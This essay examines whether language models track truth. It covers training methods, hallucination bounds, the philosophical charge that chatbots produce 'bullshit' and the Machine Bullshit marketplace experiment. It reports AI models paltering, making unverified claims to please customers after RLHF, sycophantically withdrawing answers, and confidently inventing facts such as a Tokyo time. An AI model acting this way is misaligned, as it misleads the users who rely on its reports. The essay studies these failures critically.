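# Can an AI system model the world and care about truth? What grounded verification would require

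## How does a language model come to say something true or false?

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models that have had several further rounds of training and can usually search the web and run programs. When people ask these systems factual questions, many of the answers are right, and some are wrong but written in the same fluent, assured prose. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether such a system could ever represent how things are, check its own claims and understand what a questioner means. Much of the disagreement starts from how the systems work.

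### Predicting the next token

Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The network then uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. As Coelho Mollo and Millière describe in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the training procedure compares this prediction with the token that comes next, and adjusts the network's parameters to make that token more probable in that context and the others less probable.

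Given the prompt "The capital of Australia is", a model might assign a probability of 0.82 to "Canberra", 0.11 to "Sydney" and 0.04 to "a", with the rest spread over other tokens (the numbers are invented). The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. If the document reads "Canberra", the penalty is −ln 0.82, about 0.20. If it reads "Sydney", the penalty is −ln 0.11, about 2.21, and training raises the probability of "Sydney". No part of the calculation refers to Australia. The model comes to favour "Canberra" because people who write about the Australian capital mostly get it right. Truth affects training only through this correlation between the facts and what people write, so the model is less reliable where the correlation is weak. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of GPT-3,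 an early OpenAI model, which would repeat that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

To write, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given those before it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) concludes from this that predicting and writing use the same distribution, although they call for different things. A good predictor of what people write about Australia should give "Sydney" some probability, but a good source of answers should not. A program that samples from the distribution above will print "Sydney" about one time in nine.

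Cleaning up the training text would not remove all such errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July or 7 March (the output was "03-07"), 15 June and 1 January; the real date is in autumn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not met the fact often enough cannot work it out. For arbitrary facts of this kind the paper proves a lower bound, which in simplified form is:

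error rate ≥ share of facts that appear exactly once in training − miscalibration − small correction terms

If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a base model (the network right after pretraining) to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the total probability of unseen items from the share of items seen only once in a sample. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, so the model's false answers are not copied from it. A model can avoid this minimum error rate by outputting "I don't know", but then its probabilities no longer match the text it learned from.

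### What later training changes

A base model continues text, which is often a poor way to answer a question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and a stray search query about plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, replied in two sentences that named Bush as president and gave the start and end dates of his two terms. Both outputs name the right man, but they are different kinds of text.

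Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining, and it usually starts with imitation. Developers collect up to about a million prompts with good answers and train the model on them with the same next-token objective as in pretraining. The model learns the form of an answer from these examples, and their accuracy depends on their writers.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on whole responses. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r such that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B equals e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance is about 73%. The language model then generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers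 more likely. This objective has no separate term for truth either. A true answer scores better only to the extent that raters can recognise it and like it. Lambert calls the reward a proxy for this reason, and if developers optimise it too hard, the model becomes wordy or sycophantic. RLHF has still reduced some factual errors, among which Kalai and colleagues count conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

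A newer method replaces the learned judge with a program that checks the model's output. In mathematics the program compares the final answer with a known solution, and in programming it runs the code. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that this removes a component that a model could learn to game. This is also the first stage of training that rewards the model for being right rather than for resembling text or pleasing someone. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, says that imitation teaches form, preference training teaches taste and checkable rewards teach judgment.

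Training a model on checkable problems can have a large effect on whether it answers correctly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. The network receives the word as four chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than eight separate letters. The same company made DeepSeek-R1 from the same base model by large-scale training on checkable problems. R1 writes the word out letter by letter before it answers, and reliably reaches the correct answer, 1.

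Most questions people ask have no such answer key. For open-ended tasks, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), developers have turned to rubrics, which are written criteria that another language model applies to each response. The reward is then only as good as that model's judgment. Even where an answer key exists, the scoring can favor guessing over admitting ignorance. If a correct answer scores one point and everything else scores zero, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. *KARL* (2026), drawing on earlier studies, reports that standard training of this kind tends to raise a model's confidence, make it abstain less and worsen its hallucinations. Developers can instead give partial credit for "I don't know". In the experiments in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language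 Models* (2026), a moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

### Search, code and other tools

A language model cannot learn who is president today from past text alone. Lambert uses this example to introduce tool use, which works as a loop. The model outputs a specially formatted request, such as a search query. A program outside the model recognises the request, carries it out and inserts the result into the text the model is working from. The model then continues, perhaps with another request. A model can also use this loop to run a short program it has written, for example to calculate the fiftieth digit of pi instead of recalling it.

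Tools such as web search make a model's answer depend on something outside its training text. When the president changes, the search results change, and the answer can change too without retraining. But the model receives the results as more text, from web pages that may be wrong, and it may misread them or fail to search at all.

The description of these systems as autocomplete therefore fits a base model much better than the systems people use in 2026. The output still appears one token at a time, but as Kalai and colleagues remark, human speakers also produce one word at a time, and this is little evidence of where the words come from. In a current system, the probabilities are shaped by example answers, raters' preferences and checked solutions as well as web text, and the input may include a page that the system fetched a second ago. DeepSeek used about 5% as much computing time on reinforcement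 learning for R1 as on pretraining the base model, and Lambert reports that the share going to reinforcement learning has grown since. None of this guarantees true answers, but it does mean that "it only predicts text" is no longer a complete explanation of the false ones.

### Truthful, honest, calibrated

Truthfulness is saying what is true, while honesty is saying what one believes to be true, even if the belief is wrong. Suppose a railway's assistant uses a timetable in which the last train to York leaves at 22:40, but the railway moved the train to 22:25 this morning without updating the file. If a traveller asks when the last train leaves and the assistant answers "22:40", the answer is honest but false. If the railway has set the assistant to quote every departure 15 minutes early so that customers hurry, it answers "22:25", which is dishonest but true by luck.

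The example assumes that the assistant has something like a belief. Evans and colleagues would ascribe beliefs to a system if doing so predicts its behaviour and corresponds to the computations that produce it. They leave open whether the models of their time qualified. One can judge truthfulness without settling whether a system has beliefs, because one only has to compare its statements with the world. Neither truthfulness nor honesty is enough to make a system useful or even fair. A system can mislead with true statements alone, and one that never outputs anything is perfectly truthful and honest.

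A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days for which she gives an 80% chance of rain, on 30% of the days for which she gives 30%, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is different from knowledge, because a forecaster who announces 30% every day in a town where it rains on 30% of days is calibrated, but her forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be wet. Base models are often well calibrated, because pretraining penalizes probabilities that are systematically too high or too low. Reinforcement learning can make calibration worse. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before that stage and worse calibration after it.

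A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported. The invented birthdays are the standard example. Some researchers count only falsehoods, while others count any statement without a basis in the training data or the prompt. Under the broader definition, a lucky guess is also a hallucination, and the assistant's "22:25" comes close to being one.

### Three senses of "grounding"

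People who doubt that language models can state truths often say that the models lack grounding, and engineers often reply that they have grounded theirs, but the two groups may well mean different things by "grounding". Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five uses of the term, three of which matter for truth in conversation.

Referential grounding is whatever makes a representation be about something in the world, as both the word "Paris" and a map of Paris are about the city. Evidential grounding is the support a claim gets from a source, a measurement, a computation or a proof. The nearest notion in Coelho Mollo and Millière is narrower, a link between language and a store of information. Their example is MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that looked up rules and facts about blood infections to suggest a diagnosis. Common ground is what the parties to a conversation mutually take for granted.

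*Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* (2021) traces part of the confusion to a difference between disciplines. In language processing, grounding a model usually means linking its words to a knowledge base, to images or to the surrounding discourse, whereas cognitive scientists use the term for the process by which speakers build common ground. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) summarises the classic account of that process, in which a remark joins the common ground only once the speakers have given each other enough evidence that they understood and accepted it. The paper also cites a 2024 finding that language models do less than people to build common ground and tend to presume it instead.

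The railway assistant can have some of the three without the others. Its answer may be about the right train and rest on an up-to-date timetable, and still fail because the traveller was asking about tomorrow. The traveller and the assistant may also both assume that the train leaves at 22:40. They then have common ground, but if the train leaves earlier, the traveller will miss it.

Whether an AI system can model the world and care about truth is several questions. The first is whether the network represents trains, cities and their changes in a way that it can use for prediction and inference, or represents only the text that people write about them. The second is whether anything in the system's training or design makes its statements follow the facts, so that it would answer differently if the facts and the available evidence were different. Philosophers who charge language models with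 indifference to truth deny this. The third is how to check claims, which requires something to check them against other than the system's own output, and a way to tell whether that something deserves trust. The fourth is how a system that answers people can work out what they mean and what they already believe. A system can do one of these things without being able to do the others. For example, a station departure board changes whenever the railway updates the timetable, but it has no model of the railway and cannot take in a question.

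## Are language models indifferent to truth?

In 1986 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt published *On Bullshit*, an essay about people who talk without caring whether what they say is true. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the University of Glasgow philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied his idea to chatbots and concluded that everything ChatGPT writes is bullshit, even when it is true. Some steps of their argument fail for the systems of 2026, but others are stronger than their critics suggest.

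### Liars and bullshitters

A liar has to pay attention to the truth. If she wants to send a traveller to the wrong platform, she needs a belief about which one is right. Frankfurt's bullshitter needs no such belief, because he isn't trying to report the facts or to hide them. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it the wonderful place it is. The claim may be true, or the town may owe everything to its natural resources. He doesn't know or care which, or whether anyone believes the claim, as long as the audience thinks he is sincere. Frankfurt thought bullshit "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are" because the bullshitter ignores the truth, which even a liar responds to.

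*Epistemically exploitative bullshit* explains that a liar mainly deceives his listener about a fact, and only indirectly about what he is doing. A bullshitter hides what he is doing by passing himself off as someone who is trying to inform. Frankfurt called this misrepresentation the one indispensable mark of bullshit, but at least one of his own examples seems to lack it. Fania Pascal, who was ill, told her friend Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had just been run over. She is very unlikely to have been trying to deceive him about how much she knew of injured dogs' feelings.

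Hicks, Humphries and Slater therefore distinguish two kinds of bullshit, which they define as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. It is hard bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about what he is up to, like an unprepared student bluffing through a seminar. Without that intention it is soft bullshit, like Pascal's remark.

### The case against ChatGPT

Their main argument has three premises:

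1. OpenAI designed ChatGPT to produce text that passes for human writing, and did not design it to represent the world.
2. A system with this design has no concern for the truth of what it writes.
3. Text that comes about without concern for its truth is bullshit, even when it is true.

If all three hold, every answer from ChatGPT is at least soft bullshit.

The authors base the first premise on next-word prediction. They accept that true sentences are somewhat more likely continuations than false ones, since people are right more often than chance. But they regard this accuracy as a by-product, and point out that a good human bullshitter also mixes in some truth to be convincing. Connecting the model to a database doesn't change their view, because they think the model only uses the retrieved text to make its answers more convincing.

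"ChatGPT is Bullshit" argues by cases for its second premise, that ChatGPT doesn't intend to convey truths. If ChatGPT has no intentions, the premise is trivially true. If it has some, its design indicates which ones, and the design aims at sounding human. An obvious objection is that a rock doesn't intend to convey truths either, yet it isn't a bullshitter. The paper replies that ChatGPT, unlike a rock or a dictionary, produces new sentences that look like assertions, and that its makers built it to make those sentences convincing.

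The third premise comes from Frankfurt, and it explains why they object to the word "hallucination". A person hallucinates when something goes wrong with a process that normally lets her perceive her surroundings. But when ChatGPT names the wrong capital, it is using its usual process, which also produces the right one.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" is more tentative about hard bullshit. It argues that if ChatGPT's function counts as a kind of intention, then ChatGPT tries to pass for a speaker with beliefs and an agenda of its own, and so deceives people about what it is doing. The paper acknowledges that this argument depends on controversial views about minds. It adds that a student who hands in ChatGPT's essay has intentions even if ChatGPT has none.

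### What the critics dispute

Several critics object to calling a program indifferent at all. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* argues that ChatGPT "doesn't care, because it cannot care", so calling it indifferent to truth is a category mistake, like calling a mathematical function indifferent to its output. Fisher makes a more careful version of this objection. She is willing to grant that merely lacking an attitude could count as indifference, but she argues that a bullshitter also has to say something. We normally count someone as saying something only if he has the right intentions, which is why stones on a beach that happen to spell "hi" don't count as greeting anyone.

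Fisher then revises the charge so that it can apply to a system without a mind. She defines mindless bullshitting as issuing propositional content in response to a fact-seeking prompt without having assessed that content for truth or falsity. A request for a short story isn't fact-seeking, so an invented plot doesn't count. The charge depends on whether the system has some procedure that checks content before the user sees it. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell into a pond. She knew of no such event, but ChatGPT described him falling in at a garden party in the summer of 1992 while onlookers laughed. In November the same prompt produced a reply that no such incident was on record. Fisher at first thought ChatGPT had begun to check its answers, but she notes that other users could still get false stories from the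 same or similar prompts.

By her definition, language models bullshit by default but can stop. For example, a program might compare a draft with published texts and delete or flag whatever doesn't match, or hand a calculation to software that does it. The answers wouldn't all have to be true to avoid being bullshit, since people who sincerely repeat an error aren't bullshitting either.

This seems to me the wrong place for a sharp line only in one respect: the bar is very low.

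Fisher accepts that a system passes her test even if it compares every answer with one crank website. A system that releases only the sentences it has assessed as false also passes, and she likens this to lying. Passing means that truth plays some part in what the system outputs, but its answers may still be mostly wrong.

Routledge (2025), a political theorist at Liverpool, raises a different objection in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, a short article for *Times Higher Education*. Routledge argues that the concept of bullshit doesn't fit chatbots because it requires an ulterior motive, which they lack. An actor rehearsing a play is indifferent to the truth of his lines, but he isn't bullshitting, because he has no ulterior purpose that threatens anyone's respect for truth. Frankfurt's own words support this reading. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* quotes him as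 saying that bullshitters care mainly about whether their words succeed in manipulating people. Still, the comparison with the actor is not quite fair, because a theatre audience knows it is watching a play, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about the last train takes the answer as information.

Routledge also disputes the first premise, comparing a language model to a compass. A compass needle responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but it helps people find geographic north because magnetic north and geographic north roughly agree. In the same way, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the word that makes the sentence true. A language model can therefore track truth indirectly, and how well depends on its training data and later training. A model is unreliable about birthdays that its training text hardly mentions, much as a compass is useless for finding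 north close to the magnetic pole.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater could accept all of this and reply that a compass points north without caring about north. The disagreement is about whether a system must aim at the truth to escape the charge of indifference, or whether its statements need only depend on the facts. Routledge shows that language models' statements often do depend on the facts, which leaves the question about aims open.

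Part of the dispute is about whether "bullshit" is a useful word for what language models produce. Hicks, Humphries and Slater think that the alternative, "hallucination", feeds hype and leads people to the wrong fixes. Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, argues that anyone who calls bullshit on these systems has to understand both how they work and what bullshit is, and that calling bullshit is not always a good idea. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, presents evidence that the rhetoric is counterproductive in education, and judges that Fisher, Tigard, and Gunkel and Coghlan (2025) answer the original argument only in part or not on its own terms.

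### Does the training objective settle the matter?

The first two premises go from what training rewards to what the system is for, and from that to what it lacks. Either inference can fail. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people checking a bus timetable are rarely thinking about descendants. A student who works only for marks may learn a good deal of chemistry, because that is the easiest way to do well on a well-made exam. A training objective determines which behaviour gets reinforced but not how the system produces it, so one has to examine the system to find out.

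Hicks, Humphries and Slater partly rely on a theory of function here. They compare the development of ChatGPT to artificial selection and infer its function from what developers selected. Routledge draws on the philosopher Larry Wright, who argued in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. On this account, a network that developers trained only to continue text has the function of continuing text. But developers also rewarded current models for correct answers, so getting the right answer is part of why those networks are as they are. The theory that supports the first premise for a base model therefore counts against it for a current model.

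The three authors did consider such training. They mentioned OpenAI's plans to teach the model step-by-step reasoning, doubted that this would completely solve the problem, and wondered whether the result would still be a large language model or some broader form of AI. One can use the term narrowly enough to exclude models trained this way, but then the argument no longer covers most of the products people use under the name ChatGPT.

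Rewarding correct answers isn't enough to refute the charge of indifference, however. If training gives no credit for "I don't know", it encourages a system to give the most likely answer even when that answer is probably wrong. Much like the bluffing student, the system then uses evidence to choose an answer but not to decide whether to give one.

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) blames language models' indifference to truth on RLHF rather than next-word prediction. Suppose a model without access to shipping records tells a customer that a package should arrive in three to five business days. In DeVilling's view, it does so because raters prefer helpful, polished answers and mark down admissions of ignorance. DeVilling calls an assertion bullshit when it is shaped by the impression it makes on the audience rather than by the evidence. The paper describes the result as a reward landscape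 in which truth carries no gradient, meaning that training never pushes the model towards it. That goes too far, because raters sometimes recognise and reject false answers. But the account makes the charge measurable, because researchers can compare a model's claims before and after RLHF.

### Measuring indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, made that comparison. They proposed a Bullshit Index that relates two quantities. One is the probability p that a model gives to a statement when it answers a multiple-choice question about it, which they treat as the model's belief. The other is whether the model then claims to a user that the statement is true. The index is

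index = 1 − |r|

r = (mean p of statements claimed true − mean p of statements claimed false) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

where σ is the standard deviation of p and q is the share of statements that the model claims are true. The quantity r is an ordinary correlation for the case where one variable takes only two values.

Suppose a shopping assistant gives four televisions probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 of having an OLED screen. If it tells customers that only the first two have one, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it reverses every claim, r is −0.99 and the index is still 0.01, as it should be, because a liar's statements also depend on his beliefs. If it says that only the first and last have one, r is 0 and the index is 1.

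The index compares a model's claims with its own estimates, so a model that faithfully reports mistaken estimates gets a low score. In the terms introduced earlier, the index measures something close to honesty rather than truthfulness. The formula also gives no value in the most indiscriminate case, where an assistant makes the same claim every time. An assistant that tells customers that every television has an OLED screen, for example, has no "false" claims to average.

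Liang and colleagues' main experiment simulated a marketplace with 1,200 shopping scenarios. The customer sees three products and their prices, and the assistant also sees a list of their features. The researchers varied only whether the list showed the cheapest product as having the feature the customer had asked for, showed it as lacking that feature, or left the feature out. They tested two of Meta's models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF that rewarded the user's immediate satisfaction. The table below shows the share of conversations in which Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature.

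| What the assistant's list showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before this training, the model was about 76 percentage points more likely to claim the feature when it was present than when it was absent. Afterwards, the difference was 30 points. The results for Llama-2-7b were similar, and the index rose by 0.285. The models' multiple-choice answers worsened much less than their claims to customers. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had become more uncommitted to reporting the truth than confused about it.

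This result is hard to reconcile with the view that language models are indifferent by design. The models' claims depended quite strongly on the facts before RLHF and still did to some extent afterwards, so their indifference was a matter of degree, and the reward increased it. The result fits DeVilling's diagnosis better, though the reward in this experiment was especially bad because it depended on the customer's immediate satisfaction rather than on whether the product turned out to have the feature.

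Liang and colleagues also sorted misleading language into four kinds:

- Empty rhetoric is fluent language that adds no substance, such as a red car's "style, charm, and adventure".
- Paltering is the use of true statements to mislead, as when an adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns and leaves out its high risks.
- Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, such as "studies suggest" or "in some cases".
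- Unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence.

All four became more frequent in the marketplace after RLHF. Paltering and unverified claims increased the most, by 57.8% and 55.6%. Paltering also did more damage, as the estimated loss in the value of what the buyer ended up with rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on the researchers' scale. Over 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating.

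For a wider test, they wrote BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios for 100 different assistants, and added an existing set of political prompts. RLHF increased all four kinds there too, but only by about 4 to 10%. They also tested commercial models of the time, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Telling a model to reason before it answered increased empty rhetoric and paltering, and telling it to serve both the user and a company increased all four kinds. Weasel words were the most common kind in answers to the political prompts.

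These figures need some caution. A language model, o3-mini, did the labelling. It agreed with the majority of human raters in 70 to 90% of cases, but the human raters barely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Many BullshitEval prompts also include instructions to sell something. In one, the model plays a car salesman with a used car whose engine misfires, so a cheerful pitch may reflect the instructions more than a general disregard for truth.

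The index values for commercial models are even less reliable. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952 on BullshitEval and GPT-4o scored 0.987, both close to the maximum. But the researchers used only scenarios that contained bad news about the product, so the models' estimates may have varied very little, and a correlation is usually low when one of its variables hardly varies. The paper also reports correlations of −0.48 and −0.13 alongside these scores, which would give 0.52 and 0.87 by its own formula. The decimal points are probably misplaced, since correlations of −0.048 and −0.013 would match the scores.

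The before-and-after comparison is the sounder result, but it covers only two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, from 2023 and 2024. Developers now train much larger models with several kinds of reward at once, including rewards for correct answers. The experiment shows that rewarding satisfaction can weaken the link between a model's estimates and its claims. New measurements are needed to determine how far this happens in the systems of 2026.

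### Caring about truth without feelings

When we call a person truthful, we may picture someone who feels bad about having misled a friend. We can also describe her by what she does, and this description can apply to a machine. DeVilling treats virtues such as intellectual humility in this way, as dispositions that show in a system's output. Hicks, Humphries and Slater allow something similar when they borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may ascribe wants and beliefs to a system if this helps us predict its behaviour. They think that ascribing a desire to convey truth to ChatGPT leads to bad predictions. That is an empirical claim, and it may be right about one system and wrong about another. In functional terms, a system cares about truth to the extent that:

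1. its statements vary with the facts;
2. its own estimate of whether something is true influences what it says;
3. it seeks evidence when it is unsure;
4. it revises what it has said when someone shows that it was wrong.

The marketplace experiment tests the first condition directly by changing one fact, keeping everything else the same and checking whether the claim changes. A station departure board would also pass, so the condition can't be enough. The board has no estimate of whether the 22:40 train will run, so no such estimate could influence what it displays.

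The second condition concerns how firmly a system says something as well as whether it says it. DeVilling imagines a model that answers 50 trivia questions with 70% confidence in each and gets exactly 35 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If it words every reply as "The answer is X", its confidence has no influence on its wording, and the user can't tell that three answers in ten are wrong.

DeVilling also reports an exchange from October 2024 that bears on the other two conditions. Asked what time it was in Tokyo, a commercial model answered 3:47 p.m., although it had no clock. A system that met the third condition would have looked the time up or, if it couldn't, said that it couldn't tell. When the user pointed out that it had no real-time access, the model apologised and withdrew the answer. This may not be a real revision, because the user had told it nothing about the time. Testing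 whether a model responds to reasons also requires contradicting it when it is right. A model that withdraws its answer in both cases is following the user, which researchers call sycophancy.

A system, like a person, can meet these conditions in one kind of task and fail them in another. The same model might run a program to check a sum and then tell a customer that a product probably has a feature its listing doesn't mention. Whether a system is indifferent to truth therefore depends on the task.

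Some will object that this is only an imitation of caring. A climber who checks a rope cares whether it will hold because she will fall if it doesn't, and a scientist who publishes a false result may lose her reputation. But a language model has no life that could go badly because it was wrong about Tokyo, and if it isn't an agent, it can't care about anything. On this view, the four conditions describe a good instrument, like an accurate thermometer, and we don't say that instruments care about what they measure.

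One reply is that people who consult a source mostly want to be able to rely on it, and the four conditions describe what they rely on. Having something at stake doesn't guarantee that a source is reliable, since a witness who fears prison may lie for that reason. A thermometer meets only the first condition, because it doesn't take a second reading when the first looks odd.

The objection does identify something the list leaves out. We trust people who care about the truth partly because they stick to it even when it is unwelcome or against their interests. A system may meet all four conditions when it has no incentive to violate them, then stop meeting them once a false answer would please the user more. The Llama models moved in that direction when the reward changed. A functional account should therefore require that the four dispositions persist despite such incentives, which researchers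 can test without deciding whether the system feels anything.

Blame is harder to transfer to a chatbot than to a person. A customer who buys the wrong television on a shop assistant's advice can hold the assistant responsible. If a chatbot misleads him, he has to turn to the shop that deployed it or the company that trained it. Unlike the chatbot, these businesses have something at stake, and they choose which behaviour to reward.

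## Why is suppressing false outputs not the same as tracking truth?

A system that answers "No comment" to every question never states a falsehood. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) counts such a system as perfectly truthful, and therefore scores separately how informative an answer is. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful system that never hallucinates either. It uses a calculator and a database of answers to questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", and outputs "I don't know" when neither applies. If chemists changed the symbol, the system would keep giving the old one until someone edited the database.

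Suppressing outputs through filtering, refusal or training reduces false statements but doesn't make the remaining statements depend on the facts. A system that tracks truth would say something different if the facts and the available evidence were different. Most products combine suppression with truth tracking, and a low error rate doesn't show how much they rely on each.

### How suppression works

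An output filter is a program that checks a finished answer and blocks it if it looks wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried a simple one on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and then checked whether its two answers agreed, and the system abstained if they didn't. On 4,326 factual questions, this reduced the number of wrong answers for all four models, but also the number of right ones. This kind of filter can't catch an error the model makes every time.

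Refusal training changes the model itself. Developers ask it questions with known answers and train it to reply "I don't know" to the ones it gets wrong, hoping it will also decline similar questions. One example is R-Tuning, a 2024 method that *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites.

Developers can also fine-tune a model on factuality preferences. They generate several drafts for the same prompt, check the claims in each, and train the model toward the drafts with fewer false claims. The model may learn to state facts more accurately or to leave out names and dates.

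A program that abstains below a confidence threshold needs a score for each answer. For example, it might sample ten answers to the same question and release the most common one only if it appears at least eight times.

All these methods can reduce the number of answers, which makes error rates easy to misread. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore separates the error rate among answers, the error rate per question, and coverage, which is the share of questions answered. If a system answers 40 of 100 questions and gets 2 wrong, its coverage is 40%, and its error rate is 5% among answers but 2% per question. A system that answers all 100 and gets 5 wrong has the same 5% error rate among answers but gives 95 correct answers instead of 38.

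### When a fact changes

Two systems with the same coverage and errors can still differ in whether they track the truth. Suppose a county tests two assistants with 100 questions about who holds which public office. The first, Archive, answers from what it learned in training last year. Its developers have trained away most of its mistakes, but five remain. The second, Register, looks up each office in the county's official list but misreads five entries, so both score 95.

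On Monday the mayor resigns, her deputy takes over, and the county updates its list. On Tuesday Archive still names the old mayor, while Register names the new one. The test couldn't have predicted this difference, because it compared the answers with the facts on only one day and showed nothing about what either assistant would have answered if someone else had been mayor.

Repeating the test wouldn't help much. Archive now makes six errors and Register five, a difference that is easy to attribute to chance. If the testers forget to update their answer key, they will even count Register's correct name as an error.

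More suppression doesn't solve Archive's problem either. Its developers could train it to decline questions about mayors, but then it would decline no matter who held the office. They could also retrain it with the new name, but then the developers, not Archive, would be tracking who is mayor, and Archive's answer would be out of date after the next resignation.

Archive's answers roughly tracked the facts until its training ended. If the county had elected someone else two years ago, the training text would have included that person's name, and Archive would have given that name instead.

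The philosopher Robert Nozick made this kind of dependence part of his account of knowledge in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). On his view, a person knows something only if she wouldn't believe it if it were false, a condition philosophers call sensitivity. She must also still believe it in slightly different circumstances in which it remains true. On Tuesday, Archive fails the sensitivity condition for every office that has changed hands since training, or could have. A sycophantic assistant fails the second condition because it drops a correct name as soon as a user objects.

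Nozick also held the method of forming the belief fixed. His example was a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would tell her he was fine, and she would believe them. She still knows that he is well, because looking at him is a sensitive method even though listening to the family isn't. A test of an AI system also needs to hold the method fixed, since an assistant may search the web for one question and answer the next from memory.

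Sensitivity is probably too strict as a condition on knowledge. In Ernest Sosa's well-known counterexample, a person drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in her building. She seems to know that it will soon be in the basement, but she would believe the same thing if it had snagged on the way down. Register is in the same position if the mayor resigned five minutes ago and nobody has updated the list. The definition of truth-tracking mentions the available evidence as well as the facts because no system can respond to a change if it can't find any evidence of it.

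A tester can't change public facts, such as who is mayor, but she can ask about facts that have changed since the model's training. FreshQA, a benchmark for such questions, marks each answer against the facts at a stated time. According to *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, FreshPrompt, which puts search results into the prompt, raised GPT-4's strict accuracy on FreshQA by 47 percentage points. GPT-4 is an old model, but the size of the gain shows that many of its errors came from missing or outdated information. The tester can also change a document that the system reads, as Liang and colleagues did with their product lists, although this can show only that the answer follows the document. For mathematics, where the facts couldn't have been different, she can change the numbers in the problem.

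Most benchmarks do none of this. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) lists "outcome-only scoring" among their recurring weaknesses, because a single score can't show whether a correct answer came from unsupported reasoning.

### Why models guess

The minimum error rate that Kalai and colleagues proved for birthdays is a special case of a broader result, which compares generating statements with the seemingly easier task of sorting them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid ones drawn from the same source as the training text and half of them errors picked at random. Any language model can sort this pile if we count a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

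generation error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements. The term δ measures miscalibration: it is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all statements above the cut-off and the share of the training source that they make up.

The sorting can go wrong in two ways, and both lead to false output. If an error lands above the cut-off, the model gives it a probability of more than 1/E and will sometimes generate it. If a valid statement lands below the cut-off, the model gives it too little probability, and the missing probability has to go elsewhere. A well-calibrated model can't put it on statements above the cut-off, and the valid statements below can hold at most V/E in total, so the rest goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up half of the pile.

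The bound indicates which falsehoods to expect. Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can tell correct spellings from misspellings and rarely misspells a word. Models have a minimum error rate on birthdays because there is no pattern to learn. Country capitals are just as arbitrary, but they appear so often in training data that models seldom get them wrong.

Some errors come from a weak model rather than missing facts. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, can't tell whether to continue "out of" with "her mind" or "his mind". If half the sentences begin with "She lost it" and half with "He lost it", the model must be wrong at least half the time.

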